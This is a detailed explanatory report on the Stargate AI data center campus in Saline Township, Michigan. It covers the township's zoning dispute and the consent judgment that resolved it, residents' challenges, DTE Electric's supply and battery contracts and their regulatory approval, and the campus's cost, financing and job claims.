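# The Stargate data center campus in Saline Township, Michigan, announced by OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital

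## What was announced, who does what, and how the site was obtained

The Barn is a data center campus of more than one gigawatt, under construction on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan. The township has about 2,300 people and is south of Ann Arbor in Washtenaw County. Three companies announced the campus on 30 October 2025: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing; and Related Digital, which develops data centers. The campus is named after an old red barn that the developer is keeping beside the entrance.

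The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program for building AI data centers. OpenAI launched it in January 2025 with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, as a commitment to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about what one large nuclear reactor produces. Companies state the size of data centers in units of power because electricity limits how many chips a site can run and cool. A chip count would be less useful because an operator may replace the chips several times over a building's life, while the grid connection stays much the same.

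### The releases of 30 October 2025

In *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025), OpenAI presented the campus as part of a 4.5-gigawatt partnership with Oracle. The company said the campus and six earlier sites brought Stargate to more than 8 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $450 billion of investment over three years. The joint release, Related Companies' *OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announce Stargate data center site in Michigan*, described three single-story buildings of 550,000 square feet each on 250 acres, with a closed-loop cooling system that recirculates its liquid instead of evaporating it. The companies projected 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on site and 1,500 more across the county. They expected to start building in early 2026 if the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC), the state's utility regulator, approved the electricity supply.

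In a release the same day, *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025), Governor Gretchen Whitmer's office called the campus the largest one-time investment in Michigan's history and credited it partly to legislation she had signed to lower the cost of building such facilities. None of the three releases gave the campus's cost.

The governor's office wrote that the project preserves more than 700 acres of open space, but the whole site is 575 acres, 250 of which are for the data center. The figure probably includes land in neighboring Bridgewater Township. A Related Digital spokesperson told the news site Planet Detroit that the company owns 476 acres there and has promised in writing not to develop them. The governor's office also said the developer was investing $14 million in fire departments, farmland and community projects "as requested by the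 Saline Township Board". The board requested the money as a term for settling a lawsuit that the developer had brought against the township seven weeks earlier. Neither the companies nor the governor mentioned the lawsuit.

### What each company owns and pays for

A Delaware company, RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, owns the campus. Related Digital used it to apply for rezoning in 2025. By May 2026, a joint venture of Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone owned the company, according to Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm that worked on the project's bonds. Gibson Dunn (2026), which advised Related Digital, said the deal closed on 30 April. The campus owner's job is to raise the money, put up the buildings and collect rent. The releases do not include the price it paid the farm families for the land.

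Related Digital is a young firm for a project of this size. The trade publication Bisnow reported in *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* that its parent, the real estate company Related Companies, launched it in March 2025, and that its first data center to open, a 64-megawatt expansion in Ontario, was not due until the summer of 2026. Related Digital's chief executive, Brent Behrman, pointed to his team's decades of combined experience elsewhere. The general contractor is Walbridge, a Detroit firm founded in 1916.

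Jeff Blau, who heads Related Companies, said in the October release that his firm was developing the project "exclusively for Oracle", the tenant. Pitcock (2025), a senior vice president at Oracle, wrote in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* that once the developer delivers the buildings, Oracle fits them out with computing equipment and operates them for its customer, OpenAI. Pitcock added that Oracle will pay for all the electricity, the battery storage, the new transmission lines and an on-site substation. According to the rating agency KBRA (2026), an Oracle unit called Oracle America Cloud Services LLC has four leases, one for each of the three computing buildings and one for a core building, all guaranteed by the parent, Oracle Corporation. The leases are "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

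OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle and is neither the campus's tenant nor its electricity customer. A different Oracle subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures, signed the contracts with the utility, DTE Electric. The companies' statements on the campus do not disclose the price or length of OpenAI's contract with Oracle, the minimum OpenAI must buy, or who ultimately pays for the chips. On 1 June, a joint statement on construction progress changed the description of the campus to "purpose-built exclusively for Oracle and OpenAI" (Oracle, 2026), but Oracle was still the only leaseholder.

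### If OpenAI or Oracle withdrew

If OpenAI left, Oracle would still owe the rent and would have to find other customers for the data halls or use them itself. Lenders appear to have considered a possibility like this. According to Bisnow's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, they demanded lease changes to guarantee Oracle's payments even if it did not use all the capacity. How much OpenAI would owe Oracle for leaving is undisclosed, which is the largest gap in the public account of who carries the risk.

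An Oracle withdrawal would trigger several obligations at once. The parent's guarantee covers the leases, though the companies' releases do not include the rent, the length of the leases or any right to end them early. Green Chile Ventures committed to an electricity contract of at least 19 years and must pay for at least 80 percent of the contracted demand whether or not it uses it. If the facility closes early, Green Chile Ventures owes a termination payment of up to ten years of those minimum bills. The Michigan Public Service Commission set out these terms in *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025) and made DTE Electric, not its other customers, responsible for any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures.

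These arrangements all depend on Oracle's credit. Analysts at the bank TD Cowen wrote in January 2026 that lenders were already charging Oracle-linked data center projects interest rates typical of borrowers below investment grade.

### The township refuses and the developer sues

The developer wanted this land because several 345-kilovolt transmission lines with spare capacity cross it. The developer called this "probably the most important and unique" aspect of the site, Planet Detroit reported. The township had not sought a data center. Its attorney, Fred Lucas, told The Sun Times News, a local paper, that the proposal "just suddenly came to the township" in mid-summer 2025.

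In July the developer applied for a conditional rezoning of the farmland to industrial use. Michigan law lets an applicant limit a rezoning to one use and attach enforceable conditions to it. The developer described its tenant only as a large American public company.

The planning commission recommended against the rezoning application, and on 10 September the township board refused it 4 to 1, with Clerk Kelly Marion casting the only vote in favor. Sheldon's *Saline Township Board Denies Rezoning Request for Data Center* reports that 24 residents spoke that evening, 21 of them against. Treasurer Jennifer Zink's motion gave the board's reasons. The township's master plan reserves the area for agriculture and puts industry elsewhere, inside an "Urban Service Boundary" where vacant land was available. The project would take at least 250 acres of farmland. The fire department lacked the equipment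 and training for an emergency at a data center, and noise would harm the neighbors. Zink also found that demand for data centers was regional, with no specific demand in the township.

Two days later the developer and the owners of the farmland sued in Washtenaw County Circuit Court. In three counts, they alleged exclusionary zoning, a refusal with no basis in the zoning ordinance or state law, and a violation of due process. They asked for an injunction to stop the township from interfering with the project.

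The most important claim in the complaint was exclusionary zoning. The term first described rules that kept poorer or minority residents out of wealthy areas, but in Michigan it also covers a community's unreasonable exclusion of a legitimate land use. The complaint, which The Sun Times News excerpted, relied on two Michigan cases from 1974. In *Kropf v Sterling Heights*, the court held that an ordinance which totally excludes a legitimate use carries "a strong taint of unlawful discrimination". A concurring opinion in *Smokler v Whitfield* treated a zoning category that applies to no land as invalid on its face. Saline Township's ordinance included an industrial category, I-1, but no parcel was zoned I-1 and the master plan marked none for it. The developer's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan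 Farming Community to Court*.

The township's reasoning about need was weak. David Landry, the outside lawyer it hired for the case, told residents on 24 September that the plaintiffs had offered evidence of a legitimate, lawful use with a demonstrated need, and that a court could look for that need in the surrounding area, perhaps all of Washtenaw County. If a court did so, the board's finding that demand was only regional would have helped the plaintiffs. No court ruled on the claim, so it remains unknown whether the township would have lost.

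### The consent judgment

On 1 October the board met with its lawyers in closed session for more than two hours, then reopened the meeting and voted 4 to 1 to settle. Three members who had opposed the rezoning, including Zink, voted in favor. Supervisor Jim Marion cast the only vote against. "If we lose in court, we'll cross that bridge when we come to it," he later told Inside Climate News.

The board also asked the developer to raise its offer from $2 million to $4 million for farmland preservation and from $5 million to $8 million for fire services, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The developer accepted, which raised the total, including $2 million for a community investment fund, from $9 million to $14 million. On 15 October the parties filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its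 own order and that binds both sides, and Judge Julia Owdziej signed it. The main terms below come from Sheldon, in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*, and from reports in Planet Detroit, The Saline Post and The Sun Times News.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use | A data center and accessory uses only, following the site plan of 14 August 2025; no expansion and no solar farm; no sale or lease to a tax-exempt body |
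| Land | About 200 acres stay as farmland, wetland or open space, including 47.5 acres of wetland under a conservation easement; 75-foot setbacks |
| Water | No high-water evaporative cooling; the site has its own well and sewer system |
| Neighbors' wells | Monitoring wells around the site; the data center pays to fix any well that runs dry because of its water use |
| Noise | At most 55 decibels at the property lines |
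| Payments | $4 million for a farmland trust, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for fire services, of which Saline's department gets $7 million and those of Clinton and Manchester half a million each |
| Closure | A decommissioning fund of $5 million to $10 million, reviewed every five years; the developer restores the land if the site stands unused for five years |
| Construction | A $2 million bond for infrastructure and landscaping; the developer pays for road improvements |

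Lucas said in September that the developer had agreed to two of these terms before the board's refusal: avoiding water-intensive cooling and posting a decommissioning bond. The promise to repair wells was one of the new terms, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center*. The $10 million that the companies announced in June 2026 for a recreation center in Saline is separate from the judgment.

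Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". The township's insurance for zoning cases covered at most $500,000, including legal fees, and its lawyers had heard that the landowners would add a claim for damages if the township did not settle. The lawyers also told the board about a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan, an outcome Lucas described as rare but possible. Trustee Tom Hammond said losing in court would have meant higher taxes. Lucas also did not think a refusal would save the farmland, because the owners had already taken it out of the state's preservation program.

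He also warned that if the private tenant left, the developer might bring in a public university as a partner. Public universities are exempt from local zoning, and the township would then have no control over the data center and collect no taxes from it. This was plausible because the University of Michigan was then planning a $1.2 billion data center in nearby Ypsilanti Township against that township's wishes. The ban on selling or leasing to tax-exempt bodies addresses this risk.

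Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the board should have asked for far more or refused to settle, and said the $14 million was "probably a joke" to the developer. It is about 0.2 percent of the project's cost, which local media later put at $7 billion. Bisnow reported that Blackstone had paused its financing talks after the refusal and waited for an agreement, so the township may also have had more leverage than it used. But it is hard to see how a township with $500,000 of cover could have used that leverage safely.

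### The residents' challenges

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked the court in December 2025 to let her intervene in the closed lawsuit so she could have the judgment set aside. Her first argument rested on the state's Open Meetings Act. The minutes of 1 October show the board entering closed session, voting to settle, and only then reopening the meeting. Lucas and the clerk told Planet Detroit (2025) that the minutes had a clerical error and that the vote took place before a packed hall.

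Her other arguments concerned the township's powers. Sheldon reports in *Judge Owdzie Denies Civil Suit Brought By Township Resident Kathryn Haushalter* that she argued the township's ordinance prohibits conditional rezoning and requires the township to return such applications unconsidered. On that view, the board could not lawfully have considered the proposal, and the consent judgment got around the ordinance's prohibition. She added that the board never voted in public on the judgment's final wording. Lucas replied that case law allows consent judgments to be used this way and that other communities had done so.

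On 14 January 2026, while her motion was pending, the board voted to change the property from agricultural to industrial on the zoning map, "as ordered by the Washtenaw County Circuit Court". The vote gave opponents an unexpected chance to seek a referendum, because Michigan voters can challenge a board's approval of a rezoning that way, but not a consent judgment. The Sun Times News reported that Lucas had explained this distinction to residents the previous autumn. Residents set about forcing a referendum.

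Two weeks later, on 28 January, the board voted 5 to 0 to reverse its decision. Landry said the map had to be corrected because a court cannot order a township to zone in a particular way. His other reason was that industrial zoning would let another industrial user replace the data center if it ever closed. Sheldon reported in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path* that the reversal did not affect the project, because the judgment permits it, not the zoning map. Related Digital told ClickOnDetroit, in *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum on AI data*, that any claim that the board had rezoned the property was "100% false", since a rezoning would have required notices and public hearings. That is hard to reconcile with the board's vote to rescind the industrial zoning.

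Lucas had argued in October that an industrial site would help protect the township from further exclusionary zoning claims. Since the reversal, the parcel is zoned agricultural again, and that protection now depends on a court accepting the data center itself as proof that the township allows industry. The board asked its planning commission to study where future industrial uses might go.

Judge Owdziej refused Haushalter's motion on 20 February 2026. She held that nobody can intervene by right in a closed case and that the request came too late. She also rejected the claim that the vote was secret, because the video showed an open meeting. "To say that happened in hiding or in secret just isn't accurate," she said (Meerschaert, 2026, *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected by Washtenaw County*). The video settles where the vote took place, but it is weaker evidence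 against the complaint about the final wording, because the developer had not yet accepted the board's terms on 1 October.

Alan Greene, the lawyer for the developer and landowners, had argued that the judgment should stand because too many people now relied on it. He said the developers had paid DTE a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and that $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order, Planet Detroit reported. Haushalter's lawyer, Robby Dube, objected that the hearing should have dealt only with her right to take part in the case, and said Michigan courts have allowed intervention after a final judgment.

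She then asked the same judge to reconsider, arguing that she could intervene even though the case was closed, that the judge had wrongly weighed the merits of the open meetings claim, and that the law gave her at least 60 days to file (Sheldon, *Saline Twp. Resident Appeals Denial Of Her Suit To Intervene*). Despite that article's headline, this was not an appeal to a higher court. Local outlets appear not to have reported a ruling on her request or any later appeal over the land. On 28 January, Haushalter and other residents filed a separate complaint accusing the township of skipping a required hearing on temporary structures and fencing at the site and of refusing to publish notice of the January rezoning. Environmental groups brought the case that did reach the Michigan Court of Appeals, and it concerns the electricity contracts (Earthjustice, *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval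 of DTE's Oracle Data Center*).

The most recent challenge, if successful, would keep the developer's first settlement payment, $2 million for farmland, from falling due. The developer owes that money only after approval of an industrial facilities exemption certificate, which grants a property tax abatement. The township board approved the abatement on 14 July 2026, according to Lee's *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement, cap it at original $4.8B* (2026). A month later, a resident and her attorney asked the Michigan State Tax Commission to stop it, arguing that the township had skipped crucial steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026).

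## The buildings, their capacity and their electricity supply

### Land and cooling

The three single-story computing buildings total 1.65 million square feet. They cover about 38 acres, or 15 percent of the 250-acre data center area. Besides the 75-foot setbacks, Related Companies promised "substantial screening".

The published acreage figures differ because they measure different things. The 575-acre site has 325 acres outside the data center area. Including its land in Bridgewater Township, Related Digital has about 800 undeveloped acres, enough to cover both the governor's figure of "more than 700" preserved acres and the 750-plus that Oracle gave in June 2026. The known commitments, which are the consent judgment and the developer's written promise about the Bridgewater land, cover only about 676 acres. The remaining 74 or more acres in Oracle's figure appear to depend on a press release.

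Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In the campus's closed-loop, air-cooled system, liquid carries heat from the computing equipment to coils, where fans blow air across them to cool the liquid before it recirculates. Many data centers instead evaporate water in cooling towers, which removes heat efficiently but uses up the water. A closed loop needs water mainly for the first fill and for topping up, which is why the companies compare the campus's daily water use to an office building's, though neither release gives a figure in gallons. Air cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

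### From megawatts to computing capacity

The companies describe the campus as "more than a gigawatt", and its electricity contracts are for 1,383 MW. The contract figure is facility power, the most the whole site can draw, including cooling and lighting. The companies' announcements don't give the IT power, the part that reaches the computing equipment. *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers, estimates the IT power at 988 MW. The entry, updated on 22 May 2026, also projects computing capacity equal to 2.88 million Nvidia H100 chips.

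| Quantity | Whole campus | Per building |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power (contract) | 1,383 MW | 461 MW |
| IT power (estimate) | 988 MW | 329 MW |
| H100-equivalents (estimate) | 2.88 million | 960,000 |
| Electricity per year at full load | 12.1 terawatt-hours | 4.0 terawatt-hours |

The per-building figures are based on an even split among the buildings. The annual figures are based on the campus drawing its maximum every hour of the year, so actual use will be lower.

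At a finished data center, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates the IT power from that. The Saline campus had no cooling equipment to count, so the estimate evidently comes from the contracts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a default ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.4, and dividing 1,383 MW by 1.4 gives 988 MW. With the ratio of 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for companies such as Google and Amazon, the IT power would be 1,152 MW. The 1.4 ratio looks more plausible here, though, because air cooling tends to raise the ratio.

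Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. It then multiplies the number of chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most frontier training runs use, and converts the total into H100-equivalents. For Saline, this comes to about 343 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, so the estimate assumes chips that are at least twice as efficient.

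Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this campus the range would be 706 to 1,383 MW, but the upper end is impossible because it would leave no power for cooling. The chip estimate is less certain because it also requires a guess about which chips Oracle will install by 2028.

### The supply contract

DTE Electric and Green Chile Ventures, the Oracle subsidiary, signed the supply contract on 22 October 2025, eight days before the public announcement. The public copy is heavily redacted, but DTE Electric (2025) described the main terms in its application to the MPSC and accompanying testimony.

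Green Chile Ventures could have bought electricity under D11, DTE Electric's standard rate for large customers, with a five-year commitment. The special contract keeps D11's prices and adds stricter terms. It runs until 28 February 2045, and Green Chile Ventures may renew it twice, for ten years each.

D11 charges customers for demand, the peak power they draw, as well as for energy. The contract's 80 percent minimum applies to the demand charges, compared with the 50 to 65 percent that D11 normally sets. Once the contract reaches its full capacity of 1,383 MW, the minimum is 1,106 MW, which DTE Electric values at about $230 million a year at current rates. Green Chile Ventures can delay the growth of its load by up to 12 months in total but cannot reduce the full capacity.

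If Green Chile Ventures leaves, its exit payment is the minimum charge for every month left until ten years after the date set for full load, or for 24 months if that is longer. Leaving three years after that date would cost about $1.6 billion, and leaving twelve years after it would cost about $460 million. Oracle guarantees the payments. If Oracle's credit rating is too low, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) is also required, but DTE Electric's testimony does not give the rating that triggers this.

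### The batteries

The second contract covers batteries with a combined output of up to 1,383 MW, to match the campus's full load. They connect to DTE Electric's grid at sites away from the campus, and the utility will run them like its other resources, so they are not a private backup for the campus.

DTE Electric intends to own about 65 percent of the battery capacity and contract for the rest from other owners. Green Chile Ventures pays the full cost of each project over 15 years, including upkeep, property tax and DTE Electric's authorized return on the projects it owns. In exchange, Green Chile Ventures receives what the batteries earn in the wholesale market run by the regional grid operator, MISO, minus the cost of charging them. Green Chile Ventures, rather than DTE Electric, therefore bears the risk that market revenue will not cover the cost.

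Green Chile Ventures cannot choose to end this contract, and if it defaults, it owes everything DTE Electric would still have collected. Commissioner Shaquila Myers put the minimum termination fees at $3.9 billion for the storage contract and $2.3 billion for the supply contract, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025).

Reports of the battery total differ because the MPSC approved two groups of projects on 27 March 2026. The headline of the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries, approving six energy storage contracts* (2026) gives 1,332 MW, which is easy to confuse with the campus's 1,383 MW. Of the 1,332 MW, 1,000 MW belongs to an earlier plan for DTE Electric's whole system and is unrelated to the campus. The other 332 MW is the first installment of the campus's total: Cold Creek (100 MW, Branch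 County), Fish Creek (132 MW, Montcalm County) and Pine River (100 MW, Gratiot County). The remaining 1,051 MW still needed project approval. The release also incorrectly describes all 1,383 MW as company-owned. The order approving the three projects, the Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (2026), mentions third-party projects still to come.

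The first three projects cost an average of $14.40 per kilowatt per month, according to the order. If the others cost the same, Green Chile Ventures would pay about $239 million a year for the full 1,383 MW before market revenue, or $3.6 billion over 15 years. The $3.9 billion termination fee therefore seems large enough to cover the batteries.

The campus's power supply also depends on the storage contract. If that contract ends or is not approved, and the two sides cannot agree on a remedy, DTE Electric may set a slower power delivery schedule. Green Chile Ventures must then accept the new schedule or leave and make the exit payment.

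### Whether the campus needs new generation

The October release said DTE would supply all of the power "using existing resources augmented by a new battery storage investment". A utility has to show that it can meet peak demand with a margin to spare, and DTE Electric testified that, with the campus at full load, it projected its existing resources would fall short of this requirement in at least one season. It chose batteries to fill the gap because MISO counts much more of their rated output toward the requirement than it does for renewables. In summer 2030, the share is expected to be about 96 percent for batteries, 11 percent for wind and 5 percent for solar.

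The campus would raise DTE's load by 25 percent, according to Bridge Michigan, a news site. It reported that the utility planned to buy power on the open market and run its existing plants more, partly to charge the project's batteries at off-peak times. DTE Electric said it would not delay the retirement of its Monroe power plant, whose last units are due to close in 2032. Katie Duckworth, a lawyer at the Environmental Law & Policy Center, objected that nobody had established whether clean energy or fossil fuels would charge the batteries (ELPC's *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE's Saline Township Data Center Power Plan*).

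New renewable generation will be necessary in any case. Michigan law requires utilities to match 50 percent of their retail sales, including DTE Electric's sales to the campus, with renewable energy by 2030 and 60 percent by 2035. At full load, 60 percent of the campus's use would be 7.3 terawatt-hours a year. DTE Electric considered scenarios with 443 MW and 3,247 MW of new solar, and assumed about 1,800 MW when it estimated the effect on other customers. It is supposed to settle the amount in its next long-term resource plan, due by December 2026. The companies' claim is true only in the sense that DTE Electric does not plan to build a power plant specifically for the campus.

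### What other customers pay

Oracle wrote in 2025 that it would pay for the new transmission lines and the on-site substation, but DTE Electric's testimony describes a different arrangement. The substation will cost about $300 million. The campus's owner will pay $40 million of that, and DTE Electric will ask to recover the other $260 million through its general rates. Transmission upgrades for the campus and the batteries will cost another $200 million, which the utility recovers through a surcharge on all customers. Green Chile Ventures pays a share of both amounts through its bills.

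DTE Electric argues that other customers will still benefit financially because Green Chile Ventures will pay about 18 percent of the utility's total costs, including those of existing plants and lines. There is some support for this claim. The substation and transmission upgrades initially add about $65 million to the utility's annual costs, while the minimum charge at full capacity is $230 million, so once the campus reached full capacity, it would cover the cost of the upgrades even if it were idle. The cost of the extra renewable generation is harder to judge because DTE Electric did not state it.

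The *Brief of Appellants* (2026) from the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club cites a table that DTE Electric itself submitted. The table shows delivery charges for other customers rising by almost $40 million in the first year, while charges for producing electricity fall by more. Customers who buy their electricity from other suppliers and pay DTE Electric only for delivery would pay the increase without getting the reduction. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that the project has no effect on existing customers' rates.

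In their releases, the companies and the Michigan Public Service Commission cite a $300 million saving for customers without saying what period it covers. The figure is annual, and Commissioner Katherine Peretick described it at the December meeting as "up to $300m per year". It is also the peak of DTE Electric's projection, which, according to the environmental groups' brief, starts near zero in 2026, reaches almost $300 million in 2029 and begins to fall in 2030. The saving is measured against what customers would have paid without the campus, so their bills could still rise for other reasons.

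### Approval without a hearing

Michigan law requires a hearing before a utility changes its rates in a way that raises the cost of service. If the change will not raise that cost, the MPSC may approve the request without a hearing (ex parte). Other parties then lose the chance to obtain documents and cross-examine witnesses, as they can in a contested case.

The MPSC approved both contracts ex parte on 18 December 2025, about seven weeks after DTE Electric applied. Besides making the utility responsible for any costs it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures, the commissioners set these conditions:

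- In a power shortage, DTE Electric must cut the campus's supply before that of other customers.
- Its next long-term plans must compare the resources it needs with and without the campus, and look for fair ways to recover the extra cost of renewable energy.
- It must analyze the campus's effect on its capacity requirement and on the cost of its energy-saving programs.
- It must propose a standard rate for very large customers within 90 days. This will apply to later data centers and not to the Saline campus.
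- It must report quarterly on the campus's demand and annually on Green Chile Ventures' finances and on the savings for other customers. It may file the savings report under seal.

Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents utility customers before the MPSC, objected the same day in *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025). She said the redactions made it impossible to verify the protections, including any exit fees that might apply before December 2027. The MPSC had received more than 5,500 public comments.

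The commissioners replied that they and their staff had read the full contracts and examined DTE Electric's savings model. The chair, Dan Scripps, cited similar ex parte approvals of contracts with Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan. Those contracts were for solar power to meet the customers' own renewable energy goals, so they are weak precedents for adding a load of this size to the grid. Scripps also relied on a 1997 Michigan Court of Appeals decision that let the MPSC approve a special contract ex parte because the approval did not itself raise costs, even though a later rate case might.

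The environmental groups argue that the 1997 decision does not fit this case because a future rate increase was speculative then, whereas DTE Electric has already said it will include the substation in its rates. They add that the court had deferred to the MPSC's reading of the law, a practice the Michigan Supreme Court ended in 2008. Their other main complaint is that MPSC staff reviewed the savings model on a read-only website, but it never entered the case record, so a court cannot check it.

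The groups also object to Oracle's guarantee. Six weeks earlier, the MPSC had refused to let another utility, Consumers Energy, accept a parent company's guarantee as the default security from data centers. Peretick said the collateral in the DTE Electric contracts far exceeded the standard in that order, but the public cannot confirm this because the amount is secret.

Nessel asked for a rehearing on 8 January 2026 (Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Petitions MPSC for Rehearing on DTE Data Center Special Contracts* (2026)). A week later, DTE Electric sent a letter accepting the conditions and stating that "aggregate revenues" from Green Chile Ventures would cover the cost of serving it. Nessel argued that this wording weakened the condition because it would let other customers subsidize the campus in the early years, as long as total revenues covered total costs by the end of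 the contract. The MPSC answered that the phrase did not change the conditions on cost allocation, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). That answer did not address her point about the early years.

On 27 March 2026 the three commissioners voted unanimously against rehearing or reopening the case, and against a contested case on the first batteries (Michigan Public Service Commission, *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting*, 2026). They found that the petitioners had no standing to ask for a rehearing and had not shown any error or new evidence that would justify one. The MPSC had decided the case ex parte, so the petitioners were not parties to it and lacked standing. The commissioners left the allocation of the battery costs to future rate cases, where other parties can take part.

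Nessel, the three environmental groups and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association appealed to the Michigan Court of Appeals. Nessel and the three groups filed their briefs on 6 August 2026. Nessel wants the court to cancel the approval and order a contested case (Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE's Saline Data Center* (2026)).

### Construction and expected completion

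Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 4 December 2025, ahead of the companies' schedule and two weeks before the MPSC approved the contracts. By 20 January 2026, clearing was under way for all three buildings, and on 12 March groundwork was visible for the first.

On 1 June, less than 12 weeks later, Oracle announced that all the campus's buildings were under construction and that the first data center building was "nearing completion". This probably refers to the building's shell. A working data center also needs cooling, electrical equipment and chips, and the computing load does not start until January 2027 under the contract schedule.

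Under that schedule, the campus reaches its full 1,383 MW in December 2027, or in December 2028 if Green Chile Ventures uses all of its permitted delay. Epoch AI expects the three buildings to be operating by 31 December 2028, a date based on the contract's latest deadline rather than the pace of construction. The first 332 MW of batteries are due by the second quarter of 2027, so the campus may start drawing power before any are ready.

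A delay could also affect other customers' bills. DTE filed for another rate increase in April 2026, with a decision due in late February 2027. According to The Sun Times News (2026), DTE said it intended to wait until at least 2028 before asking again, provided its first data center project comes online by the end of 2027 and regulators grant its other requests.

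## The investment, jobs and tax revenue claimed

### The cost of the campus

In October 2025 the governor's office called the campus a "multi-billion-dollar" project but gave no figure. Later figures range from $4.8 billion to $43 billion, mainly because they include different things.

| Figure | Date | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | October 2025 | Consent judgment | Probably site work and buildings |
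| $7 billion | October 2025 | Local media | Unclear |
| $10 billion | December 2025 | Reports on financing talks | The deal then under discussion |
| $16 billion | April 2026 | Related Digital | What the campus owner builds and owns, without the chips |
| $37.4 billion | May 2026 | Epoch AI | The whole campus with its chips, projected to late 2028 |
| $43 billion | July 2026 | Oracle's request for a tax abatement | Real estate and equipment, including chips |

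Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) traces the $4.8 billion to the settlement of the developer's lawsuit. The figure probably excludes most of the equipment, because Oracle and its partners later put the cost of site construction alone at more than $5 billion.

The $16 billion covers the developer's part of the project. According to Paul Hastings, the bonds pay for its "development, construction and ownership", while Oracle supplies the computing equipment. Oracle's $43 billion is the basis for a tax abatement on real property (land and buildings) and personal property (including movable equipment such as servers), so the $27 billion difference roughly measures what Oracle expects to spend on chips and other equipment. Epoch AI's projection is 13 percent below Oracle's figure, which is fairly close given that Oracle has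 not said which chips it will install.

Whether this is the largest investment in Michigan's history, as Governor Whitmer claims, depends on which figure is used. The previous record was a $7 billion expansion that General Motors announced in 2022 (Tomich, 2025, *Tax breaks, power lines help Michigan lure Stargate*). The campus would have fallen short of that at $4.8 billion, but it breaks the record at $16 billion, even without the chips. Much of the $43 billion total, however, will pay for equipment made elsewhere. The companies say only that the roughly $5 billion of site construction, about 12 percent of the total, will directly benefit Michigan contractors and suppliers.

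### The financing

The investment firm Blue Owl Capital had been the main backer of Oracle's largest data centers in the United States. On 17 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund the Michigan campus. A source told Reuters that the firm considered the leases less favorable than those in its other Oracle deals, according to Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025). Michigan Public's *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (2025) also mentions concerns about debt terms and possible delays.

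Oracle replied that Related Digital had picked "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options" and that final negotiations were on schedule (Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025)). Blackstone had been in talks since at least September, which gives this some support. But the money was probably harder to raise than Oracle suggested. Blackstone had not committed by December. In late January it was still only considering a larger role, including buying some of the debt, while other investors "balked at the risks", according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle's Michigan Data Center* (2026).

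Related Digital (2026) announced the completed financing package on 24 April, and the deal closed six days later. The package consists of $14 billion in bonds plus equity from Related Digital and Blackstone funds. *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (Arámburo, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the bond investor PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the bonds and Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity. The bonds and Blackstone's equity add up to about $16 billion, so Related Digital's stake is probably small, though the company has not disclosed it.

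The bonds pay 7.5 percent and fall due in 2045, the year the electricity contract ends. Interest comes to $1.05 billion a year, which the campus owner has to cover from the rent Oracle pays. The companies do not list OpenAI among the investors, so it supports the financing indirectly, by paying Oracle for computing.

### The jobs

The companies promise 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 jobs on site and 1,500 across the county. In their June 2026 release, they call only the 450 on-site jobs permanent. They describe the 1,500 as jobs "to support the project" and don't indicate how long those would last. The two figures add up to 1,950, but calling that total roughly 2,000 permanent jobs goes beyond what the companies have said.

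Oracle will operate the campus, so Oracle and its contractors would presumably employ the 450 on-site workers. Pitcock listed IT technicians, systems administrators, electrical engineers, security specialists, and supply chain and inventory staff, without separating the on-site jobs from those elsewhere in the county. It is less clear who would provide the 1,500 jobs elsewhere in the county, more than three for each on-site job. The companies do not explain in their announcements how they arrived at that number. Forecasts of this kind often include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their wages.

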